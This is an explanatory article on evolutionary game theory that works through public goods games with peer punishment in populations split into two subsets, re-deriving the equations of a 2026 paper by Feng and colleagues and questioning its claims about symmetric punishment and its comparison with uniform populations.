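# How dividing a population in two changes cooperation and the effect of sanctions in evolutionary games

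## The public goods game, punishment and three ways to divide a population

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests without serious fighting, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since adopted it. Players in its models need not reason. Each has a strategy and receives a payoff, and strategies with high payoffs spread because their players have more offspring or because others copy them.

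Much of the field studies cooperation, in which an individual gives something up to benefit others. Natural selection ought to remove it, yet it is common among animals and people. One of the main explanations is that cooperators punish free riders, who take the benefit without contributing. Most models of punishment assume one homogeneous population, but many real populations have distinct parts, such as managers and staff, or acacia trees and the ants that guard them. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) split a population into two subsets and let cooperators punish only the free riders in the other subset. They reported that weak punishment can then support cooperation better than weak punishment of free riders in both subsets.

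### Five players and a pool

In the public goods game, N players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by r, the enhancement factor, and shares it equally among all N, including those who contributed nothing. Players who contribute are cooperators, and the rest are defectors.

In a group of five with r = 3, if every player contributes one unit, the pool of 5 becomes 15 and each player receives 3, a gain of 2 after subtracting the contribution. If one player defects, the pool of 4 becomes 12 and everyone receives 2.4, which leaves the four cooperators with 1.4 each and the defector with 2.4. If only one player cooperates, the pool of 1 becomes 3 and everyone receives 0.6, so the cooperator loses 0.4 and each defector gains 0.6. However many of the others contribute, a player earns 0.4 more by defecting than by contributing, because a contributor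 gets back only r/N of each unit, here three fifths.

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* gives the same arithmetic in general form. If everyone contributes, each player earns r − 1, but a player who defects gains 1 − r/N whatever the others do. That gain is positive only while r is below N. Hauert (2005) shows in *Public goods games* that when r exceeds N, a contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in and cooperation spreads without help, although defectors in any mixed group still earn more than cooperators.

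*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes a typical experiment. Six strangers receive ten dollars each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into a pool and divides it equally among them. If all give everything, each leaves with thirty dollars. But each player gets back only half of their own contribution, so a purely self-interested player would give nothing. Many people contribute anyway, though contributions decline over repeated rounds and eventually stop. Microbes can face the same problem. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) opens with the example of cells that release a useful chemical at a cost to themselves, while their neighbours benefit without making any.

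### From one group to a population

To extend the game from a group of five to a population, modellers usually assume that the population is well-mixed, meaning that each group is drawn at random. The standard rule for how strategies change is replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Hauert and colleagues point out that imitation leads to the same equations without genetic inheritance if players occasionally compare payoffs with someone chosen at random and copy that person's strategy only if it earned a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference.

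Suppose half the population cooperates. A player then meets, on average, two cooperators among four co-players, and their contributions are worth 1.2 to that player. A defector ends with 1.2. A cooperator also receives the 1.2, but contributes 1 and gets back 0.6 of it, ending with 0.8. The average payoff is 1.0, so the share of cooperators falls. Defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators at any mixture, so even a population that starts with 99% cooperators ends with none.

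Peer punishment adds a second stage to the game. After the organiser has shared out the pool, each punisher fines every defector in the group an amount γ and pays a cost λ per defector. *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) describes a laboratory version in which both sums go to the experimenter, so punishers gain nothing by punishing. Many people still punish, even when they will never meet the others again, and contributions go up.

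Suppose for now that every cooperator punishes every defector in the group, which is the rule in what Feng and colleagues call a uniform population. Let the fine be 0.3 and the cost 0.1. A cooperator loses 0.4 on the contribution, as before, plus 0.1 for each defector present. A defector loses 0.3 for each cooperator present. What a player should expect depends on the other four:

| Cooperators among the four co-players | Cost of contributing and punishing | Fines for defecting |
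|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The two choices give equal payoffs when two co-players cooperate. Both columns change in equal steps, so in a well-mixed population the average payoffs depend only on the average number of cooperating co-players, which is four times the cooperators' share. The break-even share is therefore one half. Cooperation spreads to everyone if more than half the population cooperates and dies out if less than half does. This break-even share is a tipping point, or unstable equilibrium, because a population exactly at it would stay there but any small push would send it towards one end or the other. A final state's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here full cooperation and full defection each have a basin covering half the range.

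A heavier fine lowers the tipping point. At γ = 0.7 it is one quarter, so a population that starts with more than a quarter cooperators reaches full cooperation. At γ = 0.1 or less there is no tipping point, because even a lone defector among four cooperators pays no more in fines than the 0.4 that contributing would have cost. The top row of the table does not change with the fine. A lone cooperator among defectors loses 0.8 and the defectors lose nothing, so full defection is stable however heavy the fine. This kind of punishment can therefore protect cooperation once it is common, but it does not help cooperation spread from a handful of people.

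### Who pays for the punishing?

The table depends on the generous assumption that everyone who contributes also punishes. A second-order free rider, who contributes but leaves the punishing to others, saves 0.1 for each defector in the group and benefits just as much from the fines.

Hauert and colleagues allowed four strategies: contribute and punish, contribute only, do neither, and punish without contributing. Once the defectors have gone, punishers and plain contributors earn the same, so selection cannot affect the mix between them. Then a few defectors appear by chance. If there are enough punishers, the defectors die out, but punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs and not the plain contributors', so the punishers' share falls slightly. With a fine of 0.3, the threshold is one third of the population, because at that share a defector expects fines of 4 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4, exactly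 what it saves by not contributing. Once the punishers fall below a third, the next defectors to appear take over. Hauert and colleagues conclude that in the long run the population always ends up with nobody contributing and nobody punishing.

They also found that the model again has two stable outcomes, each with its own basin of attraction, if contributors occasionally learn that nobody else in their group punishes and sometimes keep their money when they learn this. Being known as a punisher is then valuable because it keeps other people contributing.

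Other modellers set the problem aside. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014), consider the case where it is "assumed away" because every cooperator accepts the extra cost, and remark that punishment is still likely to fail if the costs exceed the fines. Feng and colleagues make the same assumption without discussing it: every cooperator punishes by definition, in both their uniform and their divided population. Their results therefore concern whether committed punishers can hold off defectors, and leave open how those punishers would fare against people who contribute without punishing. Splitting the population probably would not help the punishers, since someone who only contributes saves λ in either subset.

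### Labels, communities and graphs

Researchers use "divided" and "bipartite" for at least three different arrangements.

Feng and colleagues divide the population in their model by labelling the players. A share α belongs to subset A and the rest to subset B, but groups still form at random from the whole population. The labels determine who fines whom, so a cooperator from A does not fine a defector from A. Players can change strategy but never subset, and the equations compare the cooperators of A with the defectors of A. This means that players imitate only members of their own subset, even though they play with members of both.

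In other work, a divided population means communities that rarely mix. Kaiping and colleagues, in *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015), use well-mixed subpopulations with controlled migration between them. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018), join two cliques, networks in which everyone is linked to everyone else, by a single link or a few go-betweens. Their model has no punishment. Selection does not favour cooperation in a single clique, however large the benefit, but it can in the joined pair if the benefit is large enough. The sparse connection changes who can meet whom and who can copy whom, both of which a well-mixed model holds constant.

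The third arrangement is a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of node and links only between nodes of different kinds. The nodes may be two sets of players, such as buyers and sellers or employers and employees. Fotouhi and colleagues also study this case and find that selection does not favour cooperation when every member of one set is linked to every member of the other.

The two kinds of node may instead be players and groups, with a link for each membership. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues use such a network in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011). This does not divide the population, since the group nodes only record who belongs to which group. That record still matters, as the example of scientific co-authorship in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) shows. Researchers often link authors directly and leave out the papers, so one paper by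 three people looks the same as three papers, each by a different pair of them.

Feng and colleagues call their bipartition "purely a labeling" and leave "genuinely bipartite network topologies" to future work. A reader who searches for "bipartition" will still find work on all of these arrangements.

A result from one arrangement has to be checked again before it is applied to another. In a well-mixed population, contributors who do not punish, known as second-order free riders, crowd out those who do. Helbing and colleagues, in *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), kept the same strategies and kind of fine and changed only the pattern of contact, giving each player a small fixed set of neighbours. They found that punishers could then form their own patches, away from the other contributors, and escape this competition.

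The choice of game raises a similar difficulty. Fotouhi and colleagues use a game between pairs, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give a partner a benefit, while Feng and colleagues use groups of five. This difference doesn't matter in a well-mixed population, because Hauert shows that one public goods game among N players is equivalent to N − 1 pairwise games. For a group of five with r = 3, that means four exchanges in which a cooperator pays 0.1 to give the partner 0.6. The equivalence is not enough to make the games comparable on a lattice, a regular grid where players interact with their neighbours. Perc and colleagues report that groups on a lattice link players who are not neighbours, which changes how cooperation responds to the shape of the grid.

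### Compared with what?

Any claim that dividing a population helps or harms cooperation therefore needs to specify which undivided population was used for comparison and how much punishment each population contained. In the work of Fotouhi and colleagues, neither population contains punishment. The choice of comparison is less obvious, because two joined cliques could be compared with the same two cliques unconnected or with one large clique of everyone.

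Labels change the amount of punishment. In a uniform group of three cooperators and two defectors, with the fine at 0.3 and the cost at 0.1, each defector is fined three times, and each cooperator pays 0.2 to punish them. If two of the cooperators and one defector belong to subset A, the other two players belong to subset B, and cooperators punish only defectors from the other subset, the defector in A is fined once and the defector in B twice. The total falls from six fines to three, and each cooperator pays 0.1. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that defectors receive less punishment in their divided population and that cooperators spend less on it, but they credit the improvement in cooperation to the structure of the enforcement and not to the saving alone. Comparison with a uniform population at the same γ and λ cannot separate those two explanations, because the populations differ both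 in who punishes whom and in how much punishment there is.

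## Equations for punishment across two subsets

Feng and colleagues' model can be solved by hand because most of the payoff terms cancel in the comparison between cooperating and defecting. The equations for two subsets are those for a uniform population with some of the fines removed, so it is easiest to begin with the uniform population.

### The uniform population

Suppose a share x of the population cooperates, and a player joins a group with N − 1 random others. On average (N − 1)x of them cooperate and (N − 1)(1 − x) defect. A player who cooperates can expect

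(r/N)(N − 1)x + r/N − 1 − λ(N − 1)(1 − x).

The first term is the player's share of what the others contributed. Then come the part of the player's own contribution that returns from the pool, the contribution itself, and the cost of fining every defector present. A player who defects can expect

(r/N)(N − 1)x − γ(N − 1)x,

which is the same share of the others' contributions, less a fine from every cooperator present. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves the advantage of cooperating:

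r/N − 1 + (N − 1)[γx − λ(1 − x)].

The part before the bracket is the negative of the net cost of contributing, which was 0.4 in the group of five with r = 3. The part with the bracket grows as cooperators become more common.

Under replicator dynamics, x changes at a rate equal to this advantage multiplied by x(1 − x). That factor is zero when everyone or no one cooperates, because imitation cannot bring back a strategy that no one is using. This determines how to interpret some of the simulations below.

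Setting the advantage to zero gives the tipping point:

x* = [(N − 1)λ + 1 − r/N] / [(N − 1)(γ + λ)].

With a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, in a group of five with r = 3, x* is 0.8/1.6, the break-even share of one half from the earlier table. The advantage climbs with x at the rate (N − 1)(γ + λ). (Feng and colleagues give the rate as γ(N − 1), without λ. Their tipping point is correct all the same.)

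Full cooperation is stable if cooperating still pays at x = 1, which requires

r > N[1 − (N − 1)γ].

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* has the same tipping point in different notation and gives the stability condition as a minimum fine of (1 − r/N)/(N − 1). For the group of five with r = 3, this is 0.1, as before. The cost λ does not affect this condition, because nobody has to punish in a population without defectors, but it does change the number of cooperators needed at the start.

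Feng and colleagues illustrate the formulas with groups of five and λ = 0.1. With r = 2 and a fine of 0.05, defection always wins, because full cooperation would need r above 4. Raising the fine to 0.3 creates a tipping point at 0.625. Raising r to 4.8 instead, with the fine still at 0.05, creates one at 0.733.

### Adding the labels

A share α of the population belongs to subset A and the rest to subset B. Let p be the share of A's members who cooperate and q the share of B's members who do. Feng and colleagues instead count cooperators as shares of the whole population, which gives αp for A and (1 − α)q for B.

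The fines and costs may differ between the subsets. A cooperator from A imposes a fine γ_A on each defector from B and pays λ_A to do so. A cooperator from B imposes a fine γ_B on each defector from A and pays λ_B. The subscripts refer to the punisher's subset.

Take a member of A in a group of N. Among the other players there are on average (N − 1)(1 − α)q cooperators from B and (N − 1)(1 − α)(1 − q) defectors from B. If this member cooperates, the punishment bill covers only the defectors from B. If this member defects, only the cooperators from B send a fine. The pool pays both strategies the same, as before, so the advantage of cooperating in A is

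r/N − 1 + (N − 1)(1 − α)[γ_B q − λ_A(1 − q)].

For a member of B the same steps give

r/N − 1 + (N − 1)α[γ_A p − λ_B(1 − p)].

The share p does not appear in A's expression, and q does not appear in B's, because members of the same subset affect one another only through the pool. Cooperators and defectors receive equal returns from the pool, so it does not affect the choice between them. All other influences on that choice come from the other subset.

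Cooperators in each subset can only protect cooperation in the other, so a subset in which everyone cooperates cannot defend itself. If all of B defects, a member of A who stops contributing saves 0.4 (at N = 5 and r = 3), avoids the cost of punishing B, and is not fined, even if every other member of A is a committed punisher.

The labels alone would not produce this. Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, analysed a population with two labelled subsets, in which players meet at random across the whole population but imitate only members of their own subset, as in the model of Feng and colleagues. In Masuda's model, however, a player's payoff depends on the player's own label and on what the opponent does, but not on the opponent's label. Strategy changes in both subsets therefore depend on the overall share of cooperators. For the two strategies to coexist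 in both subsets, that share would have to equal two different break-even values at once, so except by coincidence no such equilibrium exists. Masuda also found that in a coordination game, where each strategy does best when it is common, a slight difference in payoffs can leave the two subsets settled on opposite strategies. A public goods game with punishment is a coordination game in this sense, so if cooperators fine everybody but the fine affects one subset slightly more, one subset could end up cooperating and the other defecting. Cross-subset punishment rules that outcome out, as the next step shows.

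In Feng and colleagues' replicator equation, written in terms of p and q, A changes at the rate αp(1 − p) times A's advantage, and B at (1 − α)q(1 − q) times B's. Masuda's equations lack the factors α and 1 − α. A natural interpretation of these factors is that players compare themselves with somebody from the whole population but can copy that person only if their labels match, which happens less often in a small subset. The factors do not affect the equilibria or their stability, but they move the boundary between the basins of attraction, slightly in the example below.

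### Five places to rest

Feng and colleagues use N = 5, α = 0.4, a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, the same for both subsets. They vary r, but r = 3 is a convenient value to fix. Two numbers summarise the situation in each subset: how much a member loses by cooperating when the whole other subset defects, and how much they gain by cooperating when the whole other subset cooperates.

| | Subset A (40%) | Subset B (60%) |
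|---|---|---|
| Loss from cooperating if the other subset all defects | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Gain from cooperating if the other subset all cooperates | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Share of the other subset that must cooperate to break even | 61.1% of B | 75% of A |

The last row is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Members of A need fewer cooperators in the other subset than members of B do, because B is larger and a defector in A therefore meets more punishers.

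A population is at equilibrium when, in each subset, either only one strategy remains or both strategies earn the same payoff. As in the uniform population, full defection is a stable equilibrium because a lone cooperator loses 0.88 or 0.72 while the surrounding defectors lose nothing.

Two more resting points, where one subset cooperates and the other defects, are unstable. Suppose all of B cooperates and all of A defects. B's members pay to fine A, and nobody fines defectors in B, so cooperation in B declines. A's members are fined heavily and, with the numbers above, would gain 0.56 by switching to cooperation, so cooperation in A rises. Where the population ends up depends on which subset changes faster. If r is too low for the fines to make cooperation worthwhile in A, only B changes, and the whole population ends up defecting.

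Full cooperation is the fourth. A lone defector in A saves 1 − r/N and can expect (N − 1)(1 − α) fines of γ_B, while a lone defector in B saves the same amount and can expect (N − 1)α fines of γ_A. Both must lose by defecting, so full cooperation is stable only if

r > max{N[1 − (N − 1)γ_B(1 − α)], N[1 − (N − 1)γ_A α]}.

In the example, the thresholds are 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B, and the threshold for B binds. The formula does not include the costs λ_A and λ_B, just as it did not include λ in the uniform case.

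The fifth resting point lies in the interior, where each subset contains just enough cooperators to make the other indifferent. As shares of the whole population, the cooperators there are

A: [1 − r/N + (N − 1)λ_B α] / [(N − 1)(γ_A + λ_B)]

B: [1 − r/N + (N − 1)λ_A(1 − α)] / [(N − 1)(γ_B + λ_A)]

which come to 0.30 and 0.367 at r = 3, or 75% of A and 61.1% of B. Each extra unit of r lowers both figures by 0.083. At the threshold r = 1.8 the point stands at 0.40 and 0.467, so that A's cooperators make up the whole of A, and below 1.8 there is no interior point at all.

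This fifth point is a saddle, where paths approach along one line and move away in every other direction. Near the point, A's rate of change depends only on how far q is from its break-even value, and B's only on how far p is from its own. If both subsets have slightly more cooperators than at this point, cooperation grows in each, which speeds its growth in the other. If both have slightly fewer, cooperation declines in each, which speeds its decline in the other. In the matrix of partial derivatives that describes small disturbances (the Jacobian), the diagonal entries are zero and the other two are positive. The two growth rates of disturbances are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, about 0.12 and −0.12 in the example.

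Feng and colleagues prove this in their appendix, but their main text says that the internal equilibrium becomes stable once r passes the threshold, and that under equal punishment both subsets converge to it. The appendix is right. Full cooperation becomes stable at r = 1.8, with 0.4 of the population cooperating in A and 0.6 in B. The internal equilibrium that appears at the same value of r is a barrier the population must cross to reach full cooperation. A reader who took the main text literally would expect a steady mixture of cooperators and defectors, which the model does not have.

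No choice of fines can give the system an interior point that attracts all nearby states. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, showed that when the growth of each population depends only on the state of the other, the dynamics preserve a kind of volume, so a set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink. The growth rates also remain paired under other rules in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, so the saddle does not depend on using replicator dynamics.

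An interior equilibrium in a two-strategy game of this type is either a saddle or a centre, a point with closed orbits around it. In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) find that if payoffs between two populations are drawn at random and those within each population are set to zero, an interior equilibrium exists in a quarter of games and never attracts nearby states. If only payoffs within each population count, one also exists in a quarter of games, but a quarter of those are stable. In the first case, whether the equilibrium is a saddle or a centre depends on how each population responds to the other. In Hofbauer's example of males and females with conflicting interests in raising young, the responses run in opposite directions and the two populations cycle. In the punishment model, γ and λ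 are positive, so more cooperators in either subset always encourage cooperation in the other, which produces a saddle and never a cycle.

### The boundary between success and collapse

With a saddle in the middle and two stable corners, everything depends on where the population starts. Feng and colleagues trace the boundary between the two basins numerically, starting close to the saddle and running the equations backwards. Hofbauer's analysis offers a shortcut, since with two strategies in each population a certain quantity stays constant along every path. Write L_A and G_A for A's loss and gain in the table above, and L_B and G_B for B's. Adapted to the equations of Feng and colleagues, the quantity is

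(1 − α)[L_B ln p + G_B ln(1 − p)] − α[L_A ln q + G_A ln(1 − q)].

The boundary consists of the points where this quantity equals its value at the saddle, with one subset above its saddle share and the other below.

In the example at r = 3, a population with the same share of cooperators in both subsets needs that share to be about 68% to reach full cooperation. Removing the speed factors α and 1 − α changes this figure by less than one percentage point. A higher share in one subset lowers the share needed in the other. If 90% of A cooperates, 40% of B is enough, and if 90% of B cooperates, 37% of A is enough.

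### Does cooperation need symmetry?

Feng and colleagues' boldest claim about this model is that cooperation depends on symmetric punishment, with equal fines and equal costs in both subsets. They write that once punishment becomes unfair, "the system inevitably collapses into universal defection".

Their evidence comes from simulations at r = 3 with the same sizes as before, all starting with 0.3 of the population cooperating in A and 0.4 in B. The first run uses the equal fines and costs of the worked example and reaches full cooperation. In four other runs, they keep γ_A at 0.4 and λ_B at 0.2 but lower γ_B and λ_A together, to 0.38 and 0.18 in the mildest case and to 0.20 and 0.05 in the most extreme. As the gap widens, cooperation fails in both subsets.

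The starting point needs a second look because it is so close to the saddle of the equal-punishment run, which is at 0.30 in A and 0.367 in B. The population starts exactly level with the saddle in A and just above it in B, so any change that raises the saddle by a few hundredths will turn success into collapse. The runs also halve one of the fines by the end, so they change more than the symmetry.

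Both γ_B and λ_A affect only the members of A, so changing them moves only the share of B that leaves A indifferent. The saddle therefore stays at 0.30 in A, while in B it rises from 0.367 to 0.520. Since A starts at 0.30, B has no initial tendency to move, and the outcome depends on whether B's starting share of 0.40 is above or below the saddle's value in B.

One can separate the effects of unequal punishment from those of weak punishment by giving both subsets the average of the two fines and the average of the two costs in each run. In the last run, for example, both subsets would have a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.125.

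| Fine on A's defectors (γ_B) | Cost to A's punishers (λ_A) | Saddle, unequal punishment (A, B) | Saddle, averages given to both (A, B) | End state from (0.3, 0.4), both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.300, 0.367 | 0.300, 0.367 | full cooperation |
| 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.300, 0.371 | 0.303, 0.369 | full cooperation |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.300, 0.380 | 0.309, 0.373 | full cooperation |
| 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.300, 0.421 | 0.327, 0.388 | full defection |
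| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.300, 0.520 | 0.353, 0.412 | full defection |

The evenly matched populations succeed and fail in the same cases as the unequal ones. When a run starts above the saddle in one subset and below it in the other, the boundary formula gives the end state. In the last run, the evenly matched population starts below its saddle in both subsets, so it fails. With a starting point so close to the boundary, weaker fines alone would be expected to cause the collapse that Feng and colleagues attribute to unfairness.

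Lowering the cost for A's punishers makes cooperation easier to reach, whereas cutting γ_B made it harder. If λ_A falls to 0.05 while both fines stay at 0.4, B's coordinate of the saddle drops from 0.367 to 0.289, even though the cost is then four times as high for B's punishers as for A's.

Full cooperation remains stable in all four unequal runs, although Feng and colleagues say it disappears. The threshold for stable full cooperation stays at 1.8 in the first three runs and rises to 2.6 in the last, and r = 3 is above both. A population with the most unequal fines that starts with 0.35 cooperating in A and 0.55 in B ends with everyone cooperating. A population with equal fines that starts at 0.28 and 0.36 ends with everyone defecting. Unequal punishment changes how many cooperators the population needs at the start to reach full cooperation, so Feng and colleagues' "inevitably" is too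 strong.

Their other simulations call for similar caution. To show how r affects the outcome, Feng and colleagues start the equal-punishment population at the saddle's position for r = 1.8, with 0.4 cooperating in A and 0.47 in B. They report that A's cooperators hold steady at every r while B's need r above 1.8, and they infer that cooperators who start at or above their internal equilibrium sustain themselves. But A makes up 0.4 of the population, so a starting value of 0.4 means that A contains no defectors. Imitation cannot introduce any, so A would stay fully cooperative even at an r that strongly favored defection, and the run tests only B's threshold. Two runs with unequal punishment also start with no defectors in one subset, A when α = 0.3 and B when α = 0.6.

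### The smaller subset needs the larger fine

There is a form of balance that does matter in this model, and the stability condition contains it. Rewritten with a single minimum, the condition for full cooperation is

r > N[1 − (N − 1) × the smaller of αγ_A and (1 − α)γ_B].

Multiplied by N − 1, the two products are the fines that a lone defector in B and a lone defector in A can expect when everybody else cooperates. Defection breaks out where the expected fine is lower, and raising the higher one further does nothing to stop it. If total fining power is limited, so that a heavier fine from one subset means a lighter fine from the other, the threshold is lowest when

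αγ_A = (1 − α)γ_B.

Equal fines satisfy this condition only if the subsets are the same size. Otherwise, punishers in the smaller subset must impose the larger fine because they appear in fewer groups.

In the worked example, A is the smaller subset, with 40% of the population, and both fines are 0.4. A lone defector expects fines of 0.96 in A and 0.64 in B. If A's cooperators instead impose 0.48 and B's impose 0.32, the fines still sum to 0.8, but a lone defector in either subset expects 0.768, and the threshold falls from r = 1.8 to r = 1.16. At r = 1.5, these unequal fines can therefore sustain full cooperation, but the equal fines cannot. Reversing the two unequal fines, so that the larger subset imposes the larger one, raises the threshold to 2.44.

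In the unequal runs that Feng and colleagues chose, A, the smaller subset, kept the heavier fine, which by this reasoning is the helpful arrangement. With γ_A at 0.4, the threshold stays at 1.8 until γ_B falls below 0.267, so it is still 1.8 in the run with γ_B at 0.28 but not in the run with γ_B at 0.20.

Feng and colleagues come close to this result. They note that the fine that sets the threshold changes from γ_A to γ_B when α passes γ_B/(γ_A + γ_B), which is the balance condition solved for α. In their example, γ_A = 0.4 and γ_B = 0.2, so the switch comes at α = 1/3, where A fines twice as heavily as B and is half as large. The threshold there is r = 2.33. In the two cases they simulate, it is 2.6 at α = 0.3 and 3.4 at α = 0.6. They explain the lower figure by saying that A's cooperators dominate when α is small and can influence B. But shrinking A further raises the threshold, to 4.2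 at α = 0.1, because A's heavy fine reaches so few of B's defectors. The threshold is lower at α = 0.3 than at α = 0.6 because 0.3 is closer to the balance point.

The balance condition assumes a cap on total fines. Without one, raising either fine never makes full cooperation less stable, so there is no trade-off. The condition also concerns only stability, and gives little information about how many cooperators must be present at the start. At r = 3, moving from equal fines of 0.4 to fines of 0.48 and 0.32 lowers the saddle in A from 0.300 to 0.265 but raises it in B from 0.367 to 0.423. If both subsets start with the same share of cooperators, that share must be about 68% under either arrangement. The unequal fines make cooperation possible at values of r where it was impossible under equal fines, but where it was already possible, they do little to reduce the number of cooperators needed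 at the start.

Well-chosen fines cannot fully make up for unequal subsets. When the two fines sum to 0.8 and are divided in the best way, full cooperation in a group of five requires r above 1.0 if the subsets are equal, which is true of any worthwhile public good. If one subset has a tenth of the population, the best division has its members impose a fine of 0.72 and the majority a fine of 0.08, and full cooperation still requires r above 3.56.

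## Comparing divided and uniform populations on equal terms

In the example with subsets of 40% and 60%, a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, a population with equally cooperative subsets must start with about 68% cooperators to reach full cooperation at r = 3. A uniform population with the same fine and cost needs 50%. This conflicts with the main result of Feng and colleagues, who report that cross-subset punishment supports cooperation better than punishing every defector when the fine and r are both low. They also report that it gives higher social welfare (the population's total payoff).

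Feng and colleagues make conflicting claims about r. In the abstract, they give the divided population the advantage at a small r. But when they compare the two populations across a range of r, they report that uniform punishment does better below r = 3.5 and cross-subset punishment does better above it. In line with this second claim, they close by advising managers to use uniform punishment where cooperation brings low returns and cross-group punishment where it brings high ones. Yet in a further comparison at r = 2.5, they find the divided population ahead over a wide range of fines.

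### Half the fine and half the cost

The comparison is simplest when the subsets are the same size and use the same fine γ and cost λ. On average, half of the defectors whom a cooperator meets then belong to its own subset and escape punishment. If both subsets also contain the same share x of cooperators, the advantage of cooperating is the same in each:

r/N − 1 + (N − 1)[(γ/2)x − (λ/2)(1 − x)].

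This is the equation for a uniform population with both the fine and the cost halved.

Write k for (1 − r/N)/(N − 1), the net cost of contributing divided by the number of co-players. The tipping points are then

uniform: (λ + k)/(γ + λ)

divided: (λ + 2k)/(γ + λ).

In groups of five with r = 3, k is 0.1. With a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, the tipping point is 0.3/0.6, or 50% cooperators, in the uniform population and 0.4/0.6, or 67%, in the divided population. When the subsets are equally cooperative and the fine and cost are the same, the divided population's tipping point is always higher by k/(γ + λ), which is positive whenever r is below N.

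Halving the cost of punishing does not make up for halving the fine. Fines make cooperation more attractive and the cost of imposing them makes it less so. The two effects cancel when γx = λ(1 − x), which in the example happens when a third of the population cooperates. Above that share, punishment helps cooperation on balance, and halving both the fine and the cost of imposing it halves that net benefit. Contributing still costs 0.4, so the divided population needs a larger share of cooperators for punishment to offset that cost.

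The gap k/(γ + λ) is widest when r and fines are both low, the conditions under which the abstract reports an advantage for the divided population. But if fines are low enough, the divided population cannot sustain cooperation at all. Full cooperation is stable in the uniform population when γ exceeds k, and in the divided one when γ exceeds 2k. At r = 3, a fine of 0.15 makes full cooperation stable in the uniform population but not in the divided one. As r approaches N, the net loss from contributing shrinks and the gap closes.

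### Where the crossover comes from

Feng and colleagues' comparison across values of r uses groups of five, equal subsets and a cost of 0.2. The fine is 0.9 in the uniform population and 0.5 in the divided one. Putting these numbers into the equations reproduces the reported crossing at r = 3.5 exactly, but only if the comparison sets all the cooperators in the uniform population against the cooperators in subset A alone:

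| r | Uniform, fine 0.9 | Divided, fine 0.5, subset A's cooperators only | Divided, fine 0.5, all cooperators | Divided, fine 0.9, all cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

All figures are shares of the whole population at the tipping point. At r = 3.5, the uniform population needs a quarter of its members to cooperate, while the divided population needs half, a quarter from A and a quarter from B. Subset A can supply at most 0.5 because it contains only half the population. When cooperators from the whole population are counted, the curves do not cross at any r below 5. In the last column, the divided population also faces the heavier fine, and its tipping point is still higher.

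The same way of counting probably explains the advantage that Feng and colleagues find at r = 2.5, since they draw the line between the two systems where the uniform share equals the share from A. Suppose the fine is 0.8 in the uniform population and 0.5 in the divided one, with the cost still at 0.2. The uniform tipping point is 0.325 and subset A's part of the divided one is 0.321, so the divided population looks slightly better by this count. But it needs 64% of its members to cooperate, about twice the share that the uniform population needs.

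When the fines are equal, counting only A makes the divided population look better by λ/(2(γ + λ)), whatever the value of r. This apparent advantage shrinks as the fines rise, which matches the pattern Feng and colleagues describe. Their statements about r also no longer conflict, because the divided population has a much lower fine in the comparison across r, and this outweighs the effect of counting only A until r reaches 3.5.

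### Lopsided starts

The comparison so far assumes that both subsets start with the same share of cooperators. When they do not, the quantity that Hofbauer found to be constant along every path gives the answer. With equal subsets, fines and costs it takes a simple form. Let b be the divided population's tipping point, and let p and q be the shares of cooperators in A and B. Then

p^b (1 − p)^(1 − b) divided by q^b (1 − q)^(1 − b)

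keeps its starting value for as long as the population evolves. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, show that a structure of this kind exists in every game between two populations with two strategies each. It survives even if payoffs depend on the logarithm of the other population's shares, although the equilibria move.

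At the saddle, p and q both equal b and the ratio is 1. So on the boundary between success and collapse, p and q lie on opposite sides of b and the ratio is still 1.

With groups of five, r = 3, a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2, the uniform tipping point is 0.60 and b is 0.80. If 99.99% of A cooperates, the formula gives a boundary of about 10.3% cooperation in B, so a population that starts with 15% of B cooperating will reach full cooperation. Its overall starting share of cooperators is 57.5%, and a uniform population that started with the same share would collapse into defection.

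This works because imitation is slow when there are few people to imitate. At the start, members of A earn 0.65 less by cooperating than by defecting, since most of B defects. But only one in ten thousand members of A is a defector others could copy. Members of B earn 0.2 more by cooperating, because almost everyone in A would fine them for defecting. Cooperation in B passes 80% before cooperation in A falls below 80%, and cooperation then grows in both subsets.

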